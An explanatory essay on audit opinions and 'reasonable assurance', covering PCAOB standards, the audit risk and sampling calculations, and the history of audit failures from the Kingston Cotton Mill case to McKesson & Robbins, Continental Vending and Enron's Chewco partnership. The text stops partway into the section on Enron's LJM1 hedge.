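# Reasonable assurance in financial auditing and the failure of signed audit opinions

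## What a signed audit opinion says and how the auditor reaches it

In a financial audit, an independent accounting firm examines a company's accounts and signs a short report giving its opinion of them. Audits are needed because shareholders, lenders and suppliers rely on accounts they cannot check themselves, and the managers who prepare those accounts often have reasons to make the company look better than it is. In the United States, as in most countries, listed companies must publish audited accounts every year.

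The auditor gives an opinion, with "reasonable assurance", that the accounts contain no material misstatement. Reasonable assurance means a high but not absolute level of confidence, and a misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to affect the decisions of a reasonable user of the accounts. The opinion is not a guarantee, so an error in the accounts does not by itself show that the auditor broke a promise. Some accounts have turned out to be badly wrong after an auditor approved them. Arthur Andersen signed clean opinions for Enron, the US energy trader that collapsed in 2001, and EY signed them for Wirecard, the German payments company that collapsed in 2020.

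Management prepares the accounts and is responsible for them. The auditor is the accounting firm, and an engagement partner leads its team on each audit. The audit committee, drawn from the company's board of directors, hires the auditor, oversees its fee and can dismiss it. The Center for Audit Quality, or CAQ (2023), which represents US auditors of listed companies, counts this arrangement among the main reforms of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for those auditors and inspects their work. The users are everyone who relies on the result of the audit. The PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), the standard on auditors' general responsibilities, covers present and future shareholders, bondholders, lenders and other creditors.

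The auditor works for the users, but the users neither choose the auditor nor negotiate the fee. The audit committee is supposed to act for them. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* describes interviews in 2025 with more than 250 committee chairs, many of whom still used informal talks with management to judge the auditor's quality and independence. Management therefore has some influence over how the committee judges the auditor who checks its accounts.

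### The clean report, sentence by sentence

An auditor with no reservations issues an unqualified opinion, also called clean or unmodified. The model text for US-listed companies is in the PCAOB's *AS 3101* and dates from 2017. Clikeman (2018), in *AS 3101: The PCAOB's New Auditor Reporting Requirements*, called the standard the most significant change to American audit reports in more than 70 years. The standard moved the opinion to the top of the report.

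In the first sentence the auditor lists what the firm has audited: the balance sheets, the statements of income, equity and cash flows, and the notes. The auditor gives no opinion on other material in the annual report, such as the chief executive's letter and the sales forecasts, but must add a paragraph if it is materially inconsistent with the accounts.

The opinion itself is one sentence, in which the auditor writes that the statements "present fairly, in all material respects," the company's financial position on a given date, and its results and cash flows for given periods, "in conformity with" a named set of accounting rules. This is an opinion, and it does not cover immaterial errors. Because it measures the accounts against those rules, it does not indicate whether the company is a good investment.

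Under the heading "Basis for Opinion", the auditor first states that management is responsible for the accounts and the auditor for the opinion. The next sentence covers independence, meaning freedom from interests and relationships that could bias the auditor's judgment or appear to. Its wording is a little odd because the firm writes that it is "required to be independent", which describes the rules rather than the firm's compliance with them. The report's title does include the word "independent", and one commenter on a later rule change asked the PCAOB to reserve that word for firms that had complied. The PCAOB, in *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit* (2024), declined because the request fell outside the scope of the standard it was writing.

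The next sentences are also indirect. The auditor writes that the firm followed PCAOB standards, and that those standards require it to plan and perform the audit to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement, "whether due to error or fraud". In *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reminds firms that this responsibility covers fraud, and warns of a bias in which auditors plan their work around honest mistakes and overlook fraud.

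The auditor then describes how the firm assessed where the accounts were most likely to be wrong, designed procedures in response, examined evidence "on a test basis", and evaluated management's accounting principles, its significant estimates and the overall presentation. "On a test basis" means that the auditor looked at a selection, which in a large company leaves out most transactions.

Most reports then describe one or more critical audit matters. These are issues that the auditor raised, or had to raise, with the audit committee, that relate to material accounts or disclosures, and that involved especially challenging, subjective or complex judgment. The PCAOB expects most audits to have at least one. The auditor must explain why the matter was difficult and how the team addressed it, but must also state that the description does not alter the opinion or provide a separate opinion on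 that item. Readers learn which judgments were difficult, but not how close the auditor came to a different conclusion on any of them.

The report ends with the firm's signature, the year it became the company's auditor, the city and the date. The firm signs in its own name, and naming the engagement partner is optional.

The auditor does not vouch for the company's solvency. If the auditor has substantial doubt that the company can continue as a going concern, the report must include a paragraph about it, but the opinion can still be clean, and the absence of that paragraph does not guarantee that the company will survive. The auditor expresses no view on whether the managers are competent or their strategy is wise. The auditor also does not certify any single transaction, because the opinion covers the statements "taken as a whole". The difference between what the opinion covers and what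 many users believe it covers is known as the expectation gap.

### The three other opinions

An auditor who cannot sign a clean report has three alternatives. IRBA's *ISA 705 Revised*, the international standard as published by South Africa's audit regulator, lists the same three as the American rules. Crowe's *Modified Audit Opinions* (2026), a guide from an audit firm, bases the choice on whether the auditor found a misstatement or failed to get evidence, and on whether the problem is confined to part of the accounts or pervasive.

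| | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get the evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor writes that the accounts are fair "except for" a stated matter. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017) gives several model cases. In one, the company has left certain lease obligations off its balance sheet. In another, the auditor could not obtain audited accounts for a foreign affiliate in which the company holds a stake. The PCAOB requires the word "except" or "exception" and bans phrases such as "subject to", which it considers not clear or forceful enough.

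An adverse opinion means that the accounts as a whole do not present the company fairly. The model case is a company that carries its property at appraised values, contrary to US rules, and also misstates its inventories, taxes and retained earnings. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion. The model case is a company that never counted its inventory and no longer has records of what its older property cost.

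An auditor who believes that the accounts are materially wrong may not disclaim an opinion to avoid saying so. When the company itself has significantly restricted the auditor's work, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim rather than give a qualified opinion, so management cannot count on receiving a qualified opinion if it hides records.

### How much confidence is reasonable

The PCAOB defines reasonable assurance as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". The auditor obtains it by reducing audit risk, the chance of giving a clean opinion on materially misstated accounts, to an "appropriately low level". Auditors in many other countries work under ISA 200, a standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Its definition, as the PCAOB quotes it, is for practical purposes the same: "a high, but not absolute, level of assurance", which the auditor reaches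 when audit risk is "acceptably low".

Neither contains a percentage. An investor advisory group asked the PCAOB for guidance on how an auditor should decide whether the risk is low enough, with attention to changes in technology and to academic research. The PCAOB replied that this was outside the scope of the standard. Textbooks often set audit risk at 5% by convention, and the calculations below use the same figure. A shareholder who reads a clean opinion cannot find out whether "high" meant 90% or 99% to the people who signed it, and I doubt the signers could always tell him.

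The PCAOB gives several reasons why the confidence cannot be complete. Auditors test only a selection of items, and they use judgment to decide what to test, when and how much. Accounts contain many estimates, such as how many customers will never pay, that nobody can verify on the day of signing. People who commit fraud falsify documents. The filing deadline and the audit fee also limit the work, and the PCAOB lists the deadline and the wish to keep costs low among the pressures that can bias an auditor's judgment.

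Auditors also sell limited assurance, which is weaker. They do less work, mostly asking questions and looking for figures that seem out of line, and they report that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a problem. This wording doesn't commit them to the view that the accounts are fairly presented, and it could be true even if they had barely looked. Auditors give limited assurance in reviews of quarterly accounts and in part of a comfort letter, which they write to the banks that underwrite a sale of securities. The Legal 500's *PCAOB Proposes Update Rules Related To Auditor Comfort Letters* (2026) gives an example in which the auditor reports having seen nothing to indicate that long-term debt has risen since the last accounts. The existing rule allows auditors to write this only within 135 days of the end of the last period they audited or reviewed, but the PCAOB has proposed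 loosening the limit.

### Materiality, scepticism and the quality of evidence

Before testing anything, the auditor has to decide how large an error must be to matter. The PCAOB requires the auditor to consider qualitative factors as well as size, including how significant the item is to the company (inventory matters more to a manufacturer than to a consultancy), how many parts of the accounts the error affects, and what a reasonable person relying on the accounts would need. A $3 million overstatement of profit would matter to few investors if the company earned $1 billion, but it would matter to many if the overstatement turned a loss into a profit or hid a payment to the chief executive.

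The auditor must also exercise professional scepticism, which the PCAOB describes as a questioning mind and a critical assessment of evidence. This means weighing evidence that contradicts management as well as evidence that supports it, and not settling for evidence that is less than persuasive. The auditor should assume neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest. Some investors wanted a stricter starting assumption, citing an expert panel that recommended in 2000 that auditors, for part of their work, presume the possibility of dishonesty, including collusion and forged documents. The PCAOB declined, saying that such a presumption would have implications well beyond scepticism.

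It did keep a duty for auditors to consider their own bias, although several commenters objected that this was unclear. An auditor may look only for evidence that fits management's explanation, lean towards last year's conclusion, or trust the output of an automated system when other information contradicts it. The auditor may also want to avoid a dispute with a client who could buy other services from the firm.

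The PCAOB considers evidence more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly or when it comes from an independent, knowledgeable source. If a company claims to hold $50 million in a bank account, the finance director's word is the weakest support. A spreadsheet from the company's own system is somewhat better, particularly if the company has good controls over that system. A bank statement is better still, though it reaches the auditor through the company. The best evidence is an external confirmation, a reply about the balance that the auditor gets directly from the bank. When two sources disagree, the auditor must resolve the conflict rather than just pick the more convenient one.

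### The audit risk model

Auditors decide how much evidence to gather with the help of a simple formula, which aCOWtancy's *Components of Audit Risk*, a study aid for accountancy students, sets out as

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement arises. It is high, for example, in a business that takes most of its money in cash. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks, such as a second signature on payments, fail to prevent or correct the misstatement. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 8* defines detection risk as the chance that the auditor's procedures miss a misstatement that exists and could be material.

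Suppose that the auditor wants an audit risk of 5%. The auditor takes the worst case for inherent risk, 100%, and judges after testing the company's controls that they would miss half of all misstatements. Then

5% = 100% × 50% × detection risk

detection risk = 5% ÷ 50% = 10%

The auditor can therefore use procedures that would miss one material misstatement in ten. If the auditor had not tested the controls, control risk would be 100%, and detection risk would have to fall to 5%. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* says that the higher the risk of misstatement, the lower detection risk must be and the more evidence the auditor needs. The auditor can change detection risk but can only estimate inherent risk and control risk, which depend on the company.

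That makes the formula less reliable than it looks. If the auditor sets control risk at 50% but the controls are worthless, the true audit risk is 10%, double the 5% target, and nothing in the audit file will show it.

An auditor who meets the 5% target exactly has not necessarily given readers 95% confidence in a clean opinion. If the figures above apply to 100 companies, 50 sets of accounts still contain a material misstatement after the companies' own controls have operated. The auditor finds 45 of these and misses 5. If the 45 companies correct their accounts, as companies usually do, the auditor signs 100 clean opinions, and 5 are wrong. If all 45 refuse, the auditor signs only 55 clean opinions, and the same 5 wrong opinions make up about 9% of them.

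### Why 59 clean invoices may be enough, and when they are worthless

An auditor can put a limit on the error rate in a large set of invoices by testing a small random sample. Suppose that 5% of a company's many thousands of invoices are wrong. Each randomly picked invoice then has a 95% chance of being correct, and the chance that 59 of them are all correct is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. If the error rate were higher, that chance would be even smaller. An auditor who tests 59 random invoices and finds no errors can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 5%.

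The total number of invoices hardly matters once it is large. A sample of 59 invoices with no errors supports an error rate below 5% whether there are 20,000 invoices or 2 million. Greater precision costs more because it requires a larger sample. To support an error rate below 1%, the auditor needs 299 clean invoices. A single error among the 59 raises the upper limit on the error rate from 5% to nearly 8%.

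The sample size also connects to the risk model. If the auditor can accept a detection risk of 10%, and if bad luck in sampling is the only way to miss an error, 45 clean invoices are enough. At 5% the auditor needs the full 59. Good controls at the company save the auditor 14 invoices. (The calculation counts invoices and not dollars, so an auditor would normally examine the largest ones separately.)

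All of this assumes that the auditor chose the invoices at random with no help from the company, that the documents behind them are genuine, and that the auditor recognises an error when they see one.

Forgery makes the last two fail together. Suppose that 30% of a company's sales are invented. If the auditor could spot every invented sale, the chance of finding none in a sample of 59 invoices would be less than one in a billion. But suppose that the company has forged an order, an invoice and a delivery note for each invented sale, and that the auditor detects only one in a hundred of these fakes. Each invoice sampled then has only a 0.3% chance of exposing the fraud, and the auditor will find nothing wrong in 59 invoices about 84% of the time. If the forgeries are perfect, no sample will expose the fraud, however large it is.

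Testing every invoice does not help if the auditor cannot tell which ones are forged. Fieldguide, which sells software to audit firms and so has an interest in such testing, concedes that examining the full population removes sampling risk but not detection risk. Against a determined fraud, the source of the evidence matters far more than the amount. Evidence that the forger does not control, such as a reply from the customer or the bank, does help, provided that the reply is authentic.

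### The dispute over AS 1000

An auditor can therefore follow every rule and still miss a fraud. When the PCAOB rewrote its basic rules, people disagreed about who should bear the blame in such cases and how plainly the standards should warn readers that they can happen. The PCAOB proposed the new standard, AS 1000, in March 2023 and adopted it in May 2024. It replaced four standards that the accounting profession had written and the PCAOB had taken over in 2003.

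The old text included protective statements that an auditor is "not an insurer", that a properly performed audit may fail to detect a material misstatement, and that finding one later does not in itself prove that the auditor did poor work. The PCAOB's draft left these statements out and added an opening sentence about the auditor's "fundamental obligation to protect investors".

The PCAOB presented all this as modernisation. CAQ disagreed, writing that parts of the draft "would expand the auditor's responsibilities" and that the new opening might suggest a legal duty owed to investors. It asked for the "not an insurer" wording back. Of the 28 comment letters counted in CAQ's *Comment Letter Analysis* (2023), 16 came from accounting firms and related groups and only four from investors. Eleven of the 16 objected to losing the explanation of what reasonable assurance is not, and warned that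 this could widen the expectation gap. The investors largely supported the new opening, and some wanted it stronger. Another commenter cited a 2022 paper by Altiero, Kang and Peecher in which auditors prompted to think like investors were less likely to judge a misstatement material, a finding that complicates the investors' case.

The PCAOB answered that the opening "does not establish a novel duty or new form of legal obligation" and that the meaning of reasonable assurance had not changed. It added to the final text that reasonable assurance "is not absolute assurance" but left out the rest of the protective language.

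The PCAOB seems to be right on the central point. The auditor had to obtain reasonable assurance about error and fraud before 2024 and still does. But the firms' complaint about the draft had some basis. The PCAOB had proposed that auditors take into account a wide and poorly defined body of its guidance, and that they have "expertise" in SEC rules. After the comments, it limited the guidance to its formal auditing interpretations and changed "expertise" to "proficiency". Most firms accepted a shorter deadline for assembling the final audit file, which is now 14 days after they release the report instead of 45.

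The firms mainly lost sentences they could point to when an audit goes wrong, and they may get some of them back. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) reports that the PCAOB, under a new chairman, has asked whether it should bring its standards closer to the international ones. One of those standards, ISA 200, still states that an audit has "inherent limitations" and that most audit evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive".

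## How the auditor's promise came to be limited, 1895 to 1988

Accountants and courts worked out the limits of the auditor's promise over about a century, mostly in response to frauds and lawsuits. Lawrence Dicksee's *Auditing*, an English textbook of 1892, put detecting fraud first among the aims of an audit, but accountants did not agree on what they were responsible for. Chandler (1996), in *Lessons of auditors' responsibilities*, attributes this partly to the small number of court decisions about auditors. By 1896 the Court of Appeal in London had decided two cases that seemed to settle the matter.

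### Reasonable care, 1895 and 1896

The London and General Bank had lent most of its money to a small group of customers on poor security. Its auditor explained this in a detailed report to the directors but told the shareholders only that the value of the assets depended on realisation, meaning on what the bank could collect. The bank then paid a dividend it had not earned, and in 1895 the court held the auditor liable. Lord Justice Lindley reasoned that an auditor must find out the company's true financial position and state it to the shareholders, not just give them a hint that might lead them to ask for more.

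In the same judgment, Lindley wrote that an auditor is "not an insurer" and does not guarantee that the books are right. An auditor must use reasonable care and skill, and inquire further when something looks suspicious. The auditor lost the case, which is the source of the phrase that American firms wanted back in AS 1000 in 2023.

The auditors won the next case. The manager of the Kingston Cotton Mill had overstated its stocks of cotton and yarn for years to make the mill look profitable, and the auditors took the figures from certificates that he signed. They could have added the year's purchases to the opening stock, subtracted the sales and seen that the closing figure made little sense, but in 1896 the court decided that they had no duty to do so. Lord Justice Lopes called the auditor "a watchdog not a bloodhound", who may believe "tried servants of the company" if he takes reasonable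 care (reprinted in Going Concern's *#TBT*). The metaphor was already common, according to *Exploring the pedigree of the watchdog metaphor* (Chandler, 1998). *Lord Herschell on Auditors* records another judge in the litigation objecting that auditors could not reasonably go into a company's whole business to check its valuations.

The two rulings are consistent. Auditors must tell shareholders plainly when they know something is wrong, and may trust the company's officers when they have no reason for suspicion. A dishonest manager, however, has a good deal of control over whether anything looks suspicious. Kingston Cotton Mill protected auditors precisely when the person they trusted was the thief. Auditors may no longer assume that management is honest.

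### From a certificate to an opinion

Until the early 1930s, American auditors commonly "certified" that a balance sheet was correct. They dropped the word after Ultramares, a 1931 New York ruling on who may sue a careless auditor. In 1934 the profession and the New York Stock Exchange agreed on new wording, in which the auditor wrote that, "in our opinion", the accounts "fairly present" the company's position under accepted accounting principles. This was more candid, since accounts rest partly on estimates, and it gave the firms a better defence if an opinion they had held honestly proved wrong.

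### McKesson & Robbins: $19 million that did not exist

According to Clikeman's *McKesson & Robbins*, Price Waterhouse audited McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company with total assets of $87 million. In December 1938 a large fraud at the company came to light. The following March, the American Institute of Accountants (1939), then the profession's national body, sent its members a confidential summary of the evidence. About $10 million of the inventory and $9 million of the receivables (money owed by customers) did not exist. The public reaction surprised accountants. Henselmann and Hofmann's *Case 1* quotes a February 1939 *Journal of Accountancy* editorial describing a profession "accustomed to relative obscurity" and suddenly in the headlines.

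The company's president, Philip Musica, had a criminal past and used the name F. Donald Coster. Three of his brothers helped him, also under false names. On paper the company bought crude drugs from five Canadian suppliers, left the drugs with them, and sold them abroad through an agency called W. W. Smith & Co. The customers' payments supposedly went to a finance house, Manning & Company. All seven firms were dummies, and the conspirators forged the orders, invoices, shipping notices and monthly statements.

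The auditors charged 21,000 hours to the 1937 audit. They tested the drug customers' accounts, which had more than 700 open balances, against invoices, shipping papers and later collections. They also compared inventory prices, including those of drugs that did not exist, with prices in trade journals.

The auditors did not inspect the drugs or write to the customers. The profession did not require either step, and accountants had argued that they were not qualified to identify and measure a client's goods. The auditors and the president discussed writing to the customers, but the president asked them not to. They agreed it was unnecessary, partly because W. W. Smith guaranteed the accounts against losses of up to $900,000. The guarantee was fake, and even a genuine one for that amount would have covered only about a tenth of the missing receivables.

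At SEC hearings that began in January 1939, the agency's lawyers asked whether auditors should spot-check inventory, go behind invoices to prove they were authentic, and find out whether a client's trading partners existed. In its report of December 1940, the SEC found that the audits had broadly conformed in form to what the profession then considered mandatory. It blamed the failure on the auditors for doing the work with too little vigilance and curiosity. It also rejected collusion as a complete excuse, because it believed auditors of public companies could be expected to detect gross overstatements of assets and profits.

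By then the Institute had changed its rules. From 1939, wherever practicable and reasonable, auditors had to attend and test the client's inventory count and write directly to debtors to confirm receivables. Both duties still apply today. An auditor who had travelled to Canada to see the drugs would probably have exposed the fraud.

Letters alone might not have exposed the fraud. After 1934 the auditors had received confirmations of the drug inventory by mail, directly from the five suppliers, and these were forged too. The bank confirmations at Wirecard had the same problem.

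From 1941 the SEC required auditors to state in their reports whether they had followed generally accepted auditing standards, which the profession wrote. A training outline by GAO, the US government's audit office, reproduces the 1960s version, in which the objective of an ordinary audit is "the expression of an opinion on the fairness" of the accounts. The same standard included a warning that nobody could rely on such an audit to disclose fraud. Detecting fraud, which Dicksee had listed as the first object of an audit, had become something an auditor might do incidentally.

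### Continental Vending: when following the rules was not enough

If the profession wrote the standards, an auditor could argue that following them was all the law required. Three accountants from Lybrand, Ross Bros. & Montgomery made roughly this argument after the US government prosecuted them over the 1962 accounts of the Continental Vending Machine Corporation. Friendly (1969) gives the facts in detail in the appeal ruling, *United States v. Simon*.

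Harold Roth, Continental's president, had been using an affiliate called Valley to pass the company's cash to himself for stock market deals. By 30 September 1962 Valley owed Continental $3.5 million. It could not repay because it had lent about the same amount to Roth, who could not repay it either. The auditors admitted that they knew this before they signed in February 1963. They would not certify a worthless debt as an asset, so Roth and his family put up securities as collateral.

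A footnote to the accounts, Note 2, then told readers that "certain marketable securities" secured the debt and that their value exceeded the "net amount receivable". It left out that

- Roth had the money;
- about 80% of the securities were Continental's own shares and convertible bonds;
- the debt had grown to $3.9 million since the balance sheet date;
- Continental could not subtract the roughly $1 million it owed Valley, because Valley had pledged those notes to two banks.

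Collateral worth just under $3 million therefore secured a debt of $3.9 million, and most of that collateral would lose its value if Continental failed. The securities were worth $395,000 ten days after the auditors valued them. The government also argued that other lenders already had claims on about $1 million of the collateral.

Eight eminent accountants testified for the defence. Apart from the error over the net amount, they considered Note 2 consistent with accepted accounting principles and auditing standards. Seven of them thought it would have been inappropriate to mention Roth's borrowing. They said that a balance sheet describes the company, and that disclosing what an affiliate did with a loan would imply that auditors had to trace every such loan. The defendants asked the judge to instruct the jury that it could convict only if they had wilfully departed from accepted principles.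 He refused, and told the jury to decide whether the accounts as a whole fairly presented Continental's position and, if not, whether the defendants had acted in good faith. He said compliance with professional standards was evidence of good faith that might be very persuasive but was "not necessarily conclusive". The jury convicted all three defendants, and the judge fined them between $5,000 and $7,000 each.

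Friendly upheld the convictions. He accepted that auditors do not normally have to find out what an affiliate did with borrowed money. But accounting principles, he said, are meant for cases where the auditor has no reason to doubt that the company is run honestly. Once the auditor knows that the president is looting it, the auditor must either disclose this in full or make sure that the damage has been repaired and steps have been taken to prevent a repetition. Otherwise, he wrote, public reliance on the auditor's certificate would be "a snare and a delusion". He also pointed out that the defence experts had appealed generally to honest judgment and could cite no specific rule that supported leaving these facts out.

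There was a case for leniency, since the defendants made no money from the false accounts and had little reason to fear losing the client, which was already behind on its audit bill. The government argued that they wanted to hide their own earlier failures. Friendly noted that the trial judge would have taken a more lenient view than the jury did. The profession's national body, by then called the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA, 1969), filed a brief supporting the auditors' petition to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case.

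The ruling was narrower than the profession feared. It did not require auditors to hunt for wrongdoing, because these auditors already had the facts. Their position was much like that of the London and General Bank's auditor, who had also known the truth and told the shareholders too little of it.

### Whose fault is the expectation gap?

In 1974 the AICPA set up the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities to examine whether the public expected more of auditors than they could reasonably deliver. It became known as the Cohen Commission after its chairman, Manuel Cohen, a former chairman of the SEC. The commission concluded that an expectation gap existed but that users of accounts were not mainly responsible for it. It published this finding in its *Report of Tentative Conclusions* (1977) and, after a public meeting and 123 forums of accountants, kept it in its *Report, Conclusions, and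 Recommendations* (1978).

The commission considered users' expectations generally reasonable, although many users misunderstood the auditor's role. Users wanted auditors to look for fraud and illegal conduct by management, and believed auditors were doing too little of this. The commission put most of the burden of narrowing the gap on auditors and the people who prepare accounts. It attributed the gap more to the profession's slow adaptation to changes in business than to specific failures by auditors. The AICPA was the commission's main funder, so the finding about who should narrow the gap, which went against the sponsor, deserves more weight than the finding about what caused it.

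The commission recommended deleting "present fairly" from the audit report. It thought that attempts to define the phrase had been less useful than describing the judgments auditors make about accounting principles. That may be true, but "fairly presented" was also the test the jury had applied in Continental Vending. Without the phrase, auditors would have found it easier to argue that compliance with accounting principles was enough.

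Brenda Porter, an accounting researcher, tried to measure the gap by surveying interest groups in New Zealand in 1989 about the duties they expected of auditors and how well auditors performed them. She published the results in 1993. She divided the gap into three parts, which *Impact of Audit Education on Perceptions of Deficient Auditor Performance* defines as follows (the shares are from Porter's survey).

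| Part of the gap | What it means | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient performance | Auditors appear to do an existing duty badly | 16% |
| Deficient standards | The public reasonably expects a duty that no rule or law imposes | 50% |
| Unreasonable expectations | The public expects something auditors cannot reasonably do | 34% |

On these figures, educating the public could close at most about a third of the gap, and changing the rules could close more. The performance share measures respondents' opinions of auditors, whose actual work may have been better or worse. The line between the other two shares depends on what one considers reasonable, and that is most of what people disagree about.

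Whether an audit failure is blamed on deficient standards or deficient performance also depends on its date. When Price Waterhouse did not write to McKesson's customers in 1937, the standards were deficient because they did not yet require such letters, but by 1940 an auditor who omitted them without good reason would have performed deficiently.

The profession has tended instead to attribute the expectation gap to misperceptions among users and the public, as Quick notes in a review of research. *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), published by ACCA, an accountants' association, drew on a survey of 11,000 members of the public and divided the gap into knowledge, performance and "evolution". By including evolution, it conceded that audits may have to change.

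### "Reasonable assurance" reaches the reader

In 1988 the AICPA's standard-setting board issued nine new standards intended to narrow the expectation gap. One of them replaced a report form that had changed little since the 1940s. In the old report, the auditor said the firm had followed generally accepted auditing standards and had made such tests "as we considered necessary in the circumstances", and then gave the opinion. The new report stated that management was responsible for the accounts and introduced the wording about "reasonable assurance" and evidence examined "on a test basis" that auditors still use. The board kept the phrase "present fairly", against the Cohen Commission's advice.

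This can be read as honest disclosure. Auditors had always tested samples, and Lindley had said in 1895 that they guaranteed nothing, but a shareholder could hardly have learned this from the old report. Another of the nine standards also expanded auditors' duty. It required them to design their work to give reasonable assurance of detecting material fraud as well as error, which reversed the disclaimer of the 1960s.

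A less charitable interpretation is that the profession, which wrote its own standards, used them to reduce its duty and then published the limits where a court would see them. The history before 1988 gives this some support. Auditors stopped using the word "certify" after a lawsuit, began counting inventory only after a scandal, and for decades told the public not to rely on them to find fraud. The interpretation fits the 1988 changes less well, because auditors also took on more responsibility for fraud that year.

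The wording was still not very informative. The 1988 report did not explain that "reasonable" meant a high level of assurance, and it did not mention fraud, although the standards now covered it. AS 3101 added the words "whether due to error or fraud" to the standard report for US-listed companies only in 2017.

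## Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, 1997 to 2001

Arthur Andersen gave clean opinions on Enron's accounts for each year from 1997 to 2000. On 16 October 2001, Enron announced a $544 million charge against its profits and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, which is what a company owns minus what it owes. On 8 November it said it would restate its accounts for all four years, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy.

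Much of the evidence about the accounting comes from *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), usually called the Powers Report. Enron's board appointed the three, all directors, to investigate. They could not compel anyone to testify, and they took accounting advice from Deloitte & Touche, a competitor of Andersen. Winokur had chaired the finance committee that considered several of the deals, so he left judging the board's conduct to the other two, who blamed the board as well as Andersen. This makes it hard to dismiss the report as an attempt to shift the blame onto the auditor.

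### How a 3% investment could hide the other 97%

In the late 1990s Enron was spending heavily on power plants, pipelines and other projects that would not earn much for years. Borrowing more would have threatened its credit rating, which its energy trading business depended on, and issuing new shares would have reduced its earnings per share. Enron therefore looked for ways to raise money that would not show up as debt in its accounts.

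Enron could raise money without reporting new debt by using a special-purpose entity, a separate company or partnership set up for a single deal. Suppose Enron wants to raise $100 million from a power plant. It sets up an entity that borrows $97 million from a bank, takes $3 million from an outside investor, and pays Enron $100 million for the plant. If Enron has to consolidate the entity, it adds the entity's assets and debts to its own, so its accounts look much as if it had borrowed the $97 million itself. If it does not have to consolidate, Enron reports $100 million in cash, perhaps a profit on the sale, and no new debt.

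American accounting rules presumed that a company would consolidate an entity it had set up in this way. The company could avoid consolidation only if an independent owner controlled the entity, invested at least 3% of its capital, and kept that money at risk throughout the deal. Money was not at risk if someone had guaranteed it or if the investor got it back early. The SEC's staff regarded 3% as a minimum, and some deals needed more.

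A company could keep all of an entity's debt off its accounts if the entity had 3% outside equity, but none of it if the entity had 2.9%. Companies therefore had a reason to aim for exactly 3%, which gave auditors a reason to check carefully that the 3% was real.

### Chewco: $11.5 million of equity, less than half of it at risk

In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, each put $250 million into an investment partnership called JEDI. They controlled it jointly, so Enron did not consolidate it. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to join a larger partnership and agreed that CalPERS would sell its share of JEDI for $383 million. Unless an independent partner took over that share, Enron would have to put JEDI's debt on its own balance sheet.

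Enron's finance staff created a new entity, Chewco, to take it over. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, had wanted to run Chewco himself, but lawyers advised him that Enron would have to disclose this to shareholders. Michael Kopper, a more junior employee who reported to Fastow, ran it instead. They looked for outside investors and found none. By the end of December, Chewco had three sources of money:

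- a $240 million loan from Barclays, which Enron guaranteed;
- a $132 million advance from JEDI;
- $11.5 million of equity.

These add up to $383.5 million, and 3% of that is $11.5 million, so Chewco appeared to have exactly the equity it needed. But Kopper supplied only $125,000 of it. Barclays lent the other $11.4 million to two shell companies in Chewco's ownership chain. The loan papers used the word "certificates" for the notes and "yield" for the interest, so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. Powers and colleagues say that this was not unusual at the time.

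Barclays also wanted security, so when the deal closed on 30 December 1997, JEDI wired $6.6 million to reserve accounts that the shell companies had pledged to the bank. If Chewco failed, Barclays could keep that money, so more than half of the supposed equity was not at risk. Applying the rule more strictly reduces the outside equity further.

| How one counts Chewco's outside equity | Amount | Share of capital |
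|---|---|---|
| As Enron presented it | $11.5 million | 3.0% |
| Without the $125,000 from Kopper, an Enron employee | $11.4 million | 2.97% |
| With Kopper's money, after deducting the cash held for Barclays | $4.9 million | 1.3% |
| With the Barclays money treated as a loan | $0.1 million | 0.03% |

Chewco therefore failed the test from the start, by $6.6 million. Enron should have consolidated both Chewco and JEDI, because JEDI could stay off Enron's books only if it had an independent partner. The correction added $711 million of debt to Enron's 1997 accounts and reduced that year's net income by $28 million, from a reported $105 million.

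### The $51 million that Andersen found and let go

Andersen missed the Chewco error in 1997 but found others. Its team proposed adjustments of about $51 million to that year's accounts, equal to about 49% of reported net income. Enron declined to make them, and Andersen signed a clean opinion because it judged the amount immaterial.

Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, defended the decision before Congress in December 2001. He said the team had compared the $51 million with "normalised" earnings, meaning what Enron would have earned without the unusual charges that had depressed its 1997 profit. The idea behind this is reasonable. If one-off costs reduce a large company's profit to $1 million for a year, an error of $100,000 does not become important to investors who want to know what the company normally earns.

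The figures still only weakly support treating the $51 million in adjustments as immaterial. Auditors often use about 5% of profit as a first test of materiality, and by that test profit would have had to be roughly $1 billion. Enron did not report that much net income in any year from 1997 to 2000, and its highest figure, $979 million in 2000, was overstated. Even against the $703 million it reported for 1998, the adjustments would have come to 7%. Investors in early 1998 could also see the $105 million in reported profit but not the $51 million in adjustments, so they could not judge for themselves whether the adjustments mattered.

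If the $51 million and the $28 million for Chewco are both after tax and do not overlap, Enron's true net income for 1997 was about $26 million, a quarter of what it reported. Enron may have hidden the Chewco amount from its auditor, but the auditor had itself calculated the $51 million.

### LJM1: the first hedge with Enron's own shares

In June 1999 the board allowed Fastow to run an outside partnership, LJM1, that would do business with Enron while he remained its chief financial officer. The first deal involved shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company. Enron had paid $10 million for them in 1998, and by May 1999 they were worth about $300 million. Enron had agreed not to sell them before the end of the year, and because it valued them at their market price, any fall would reduce its reported profit.

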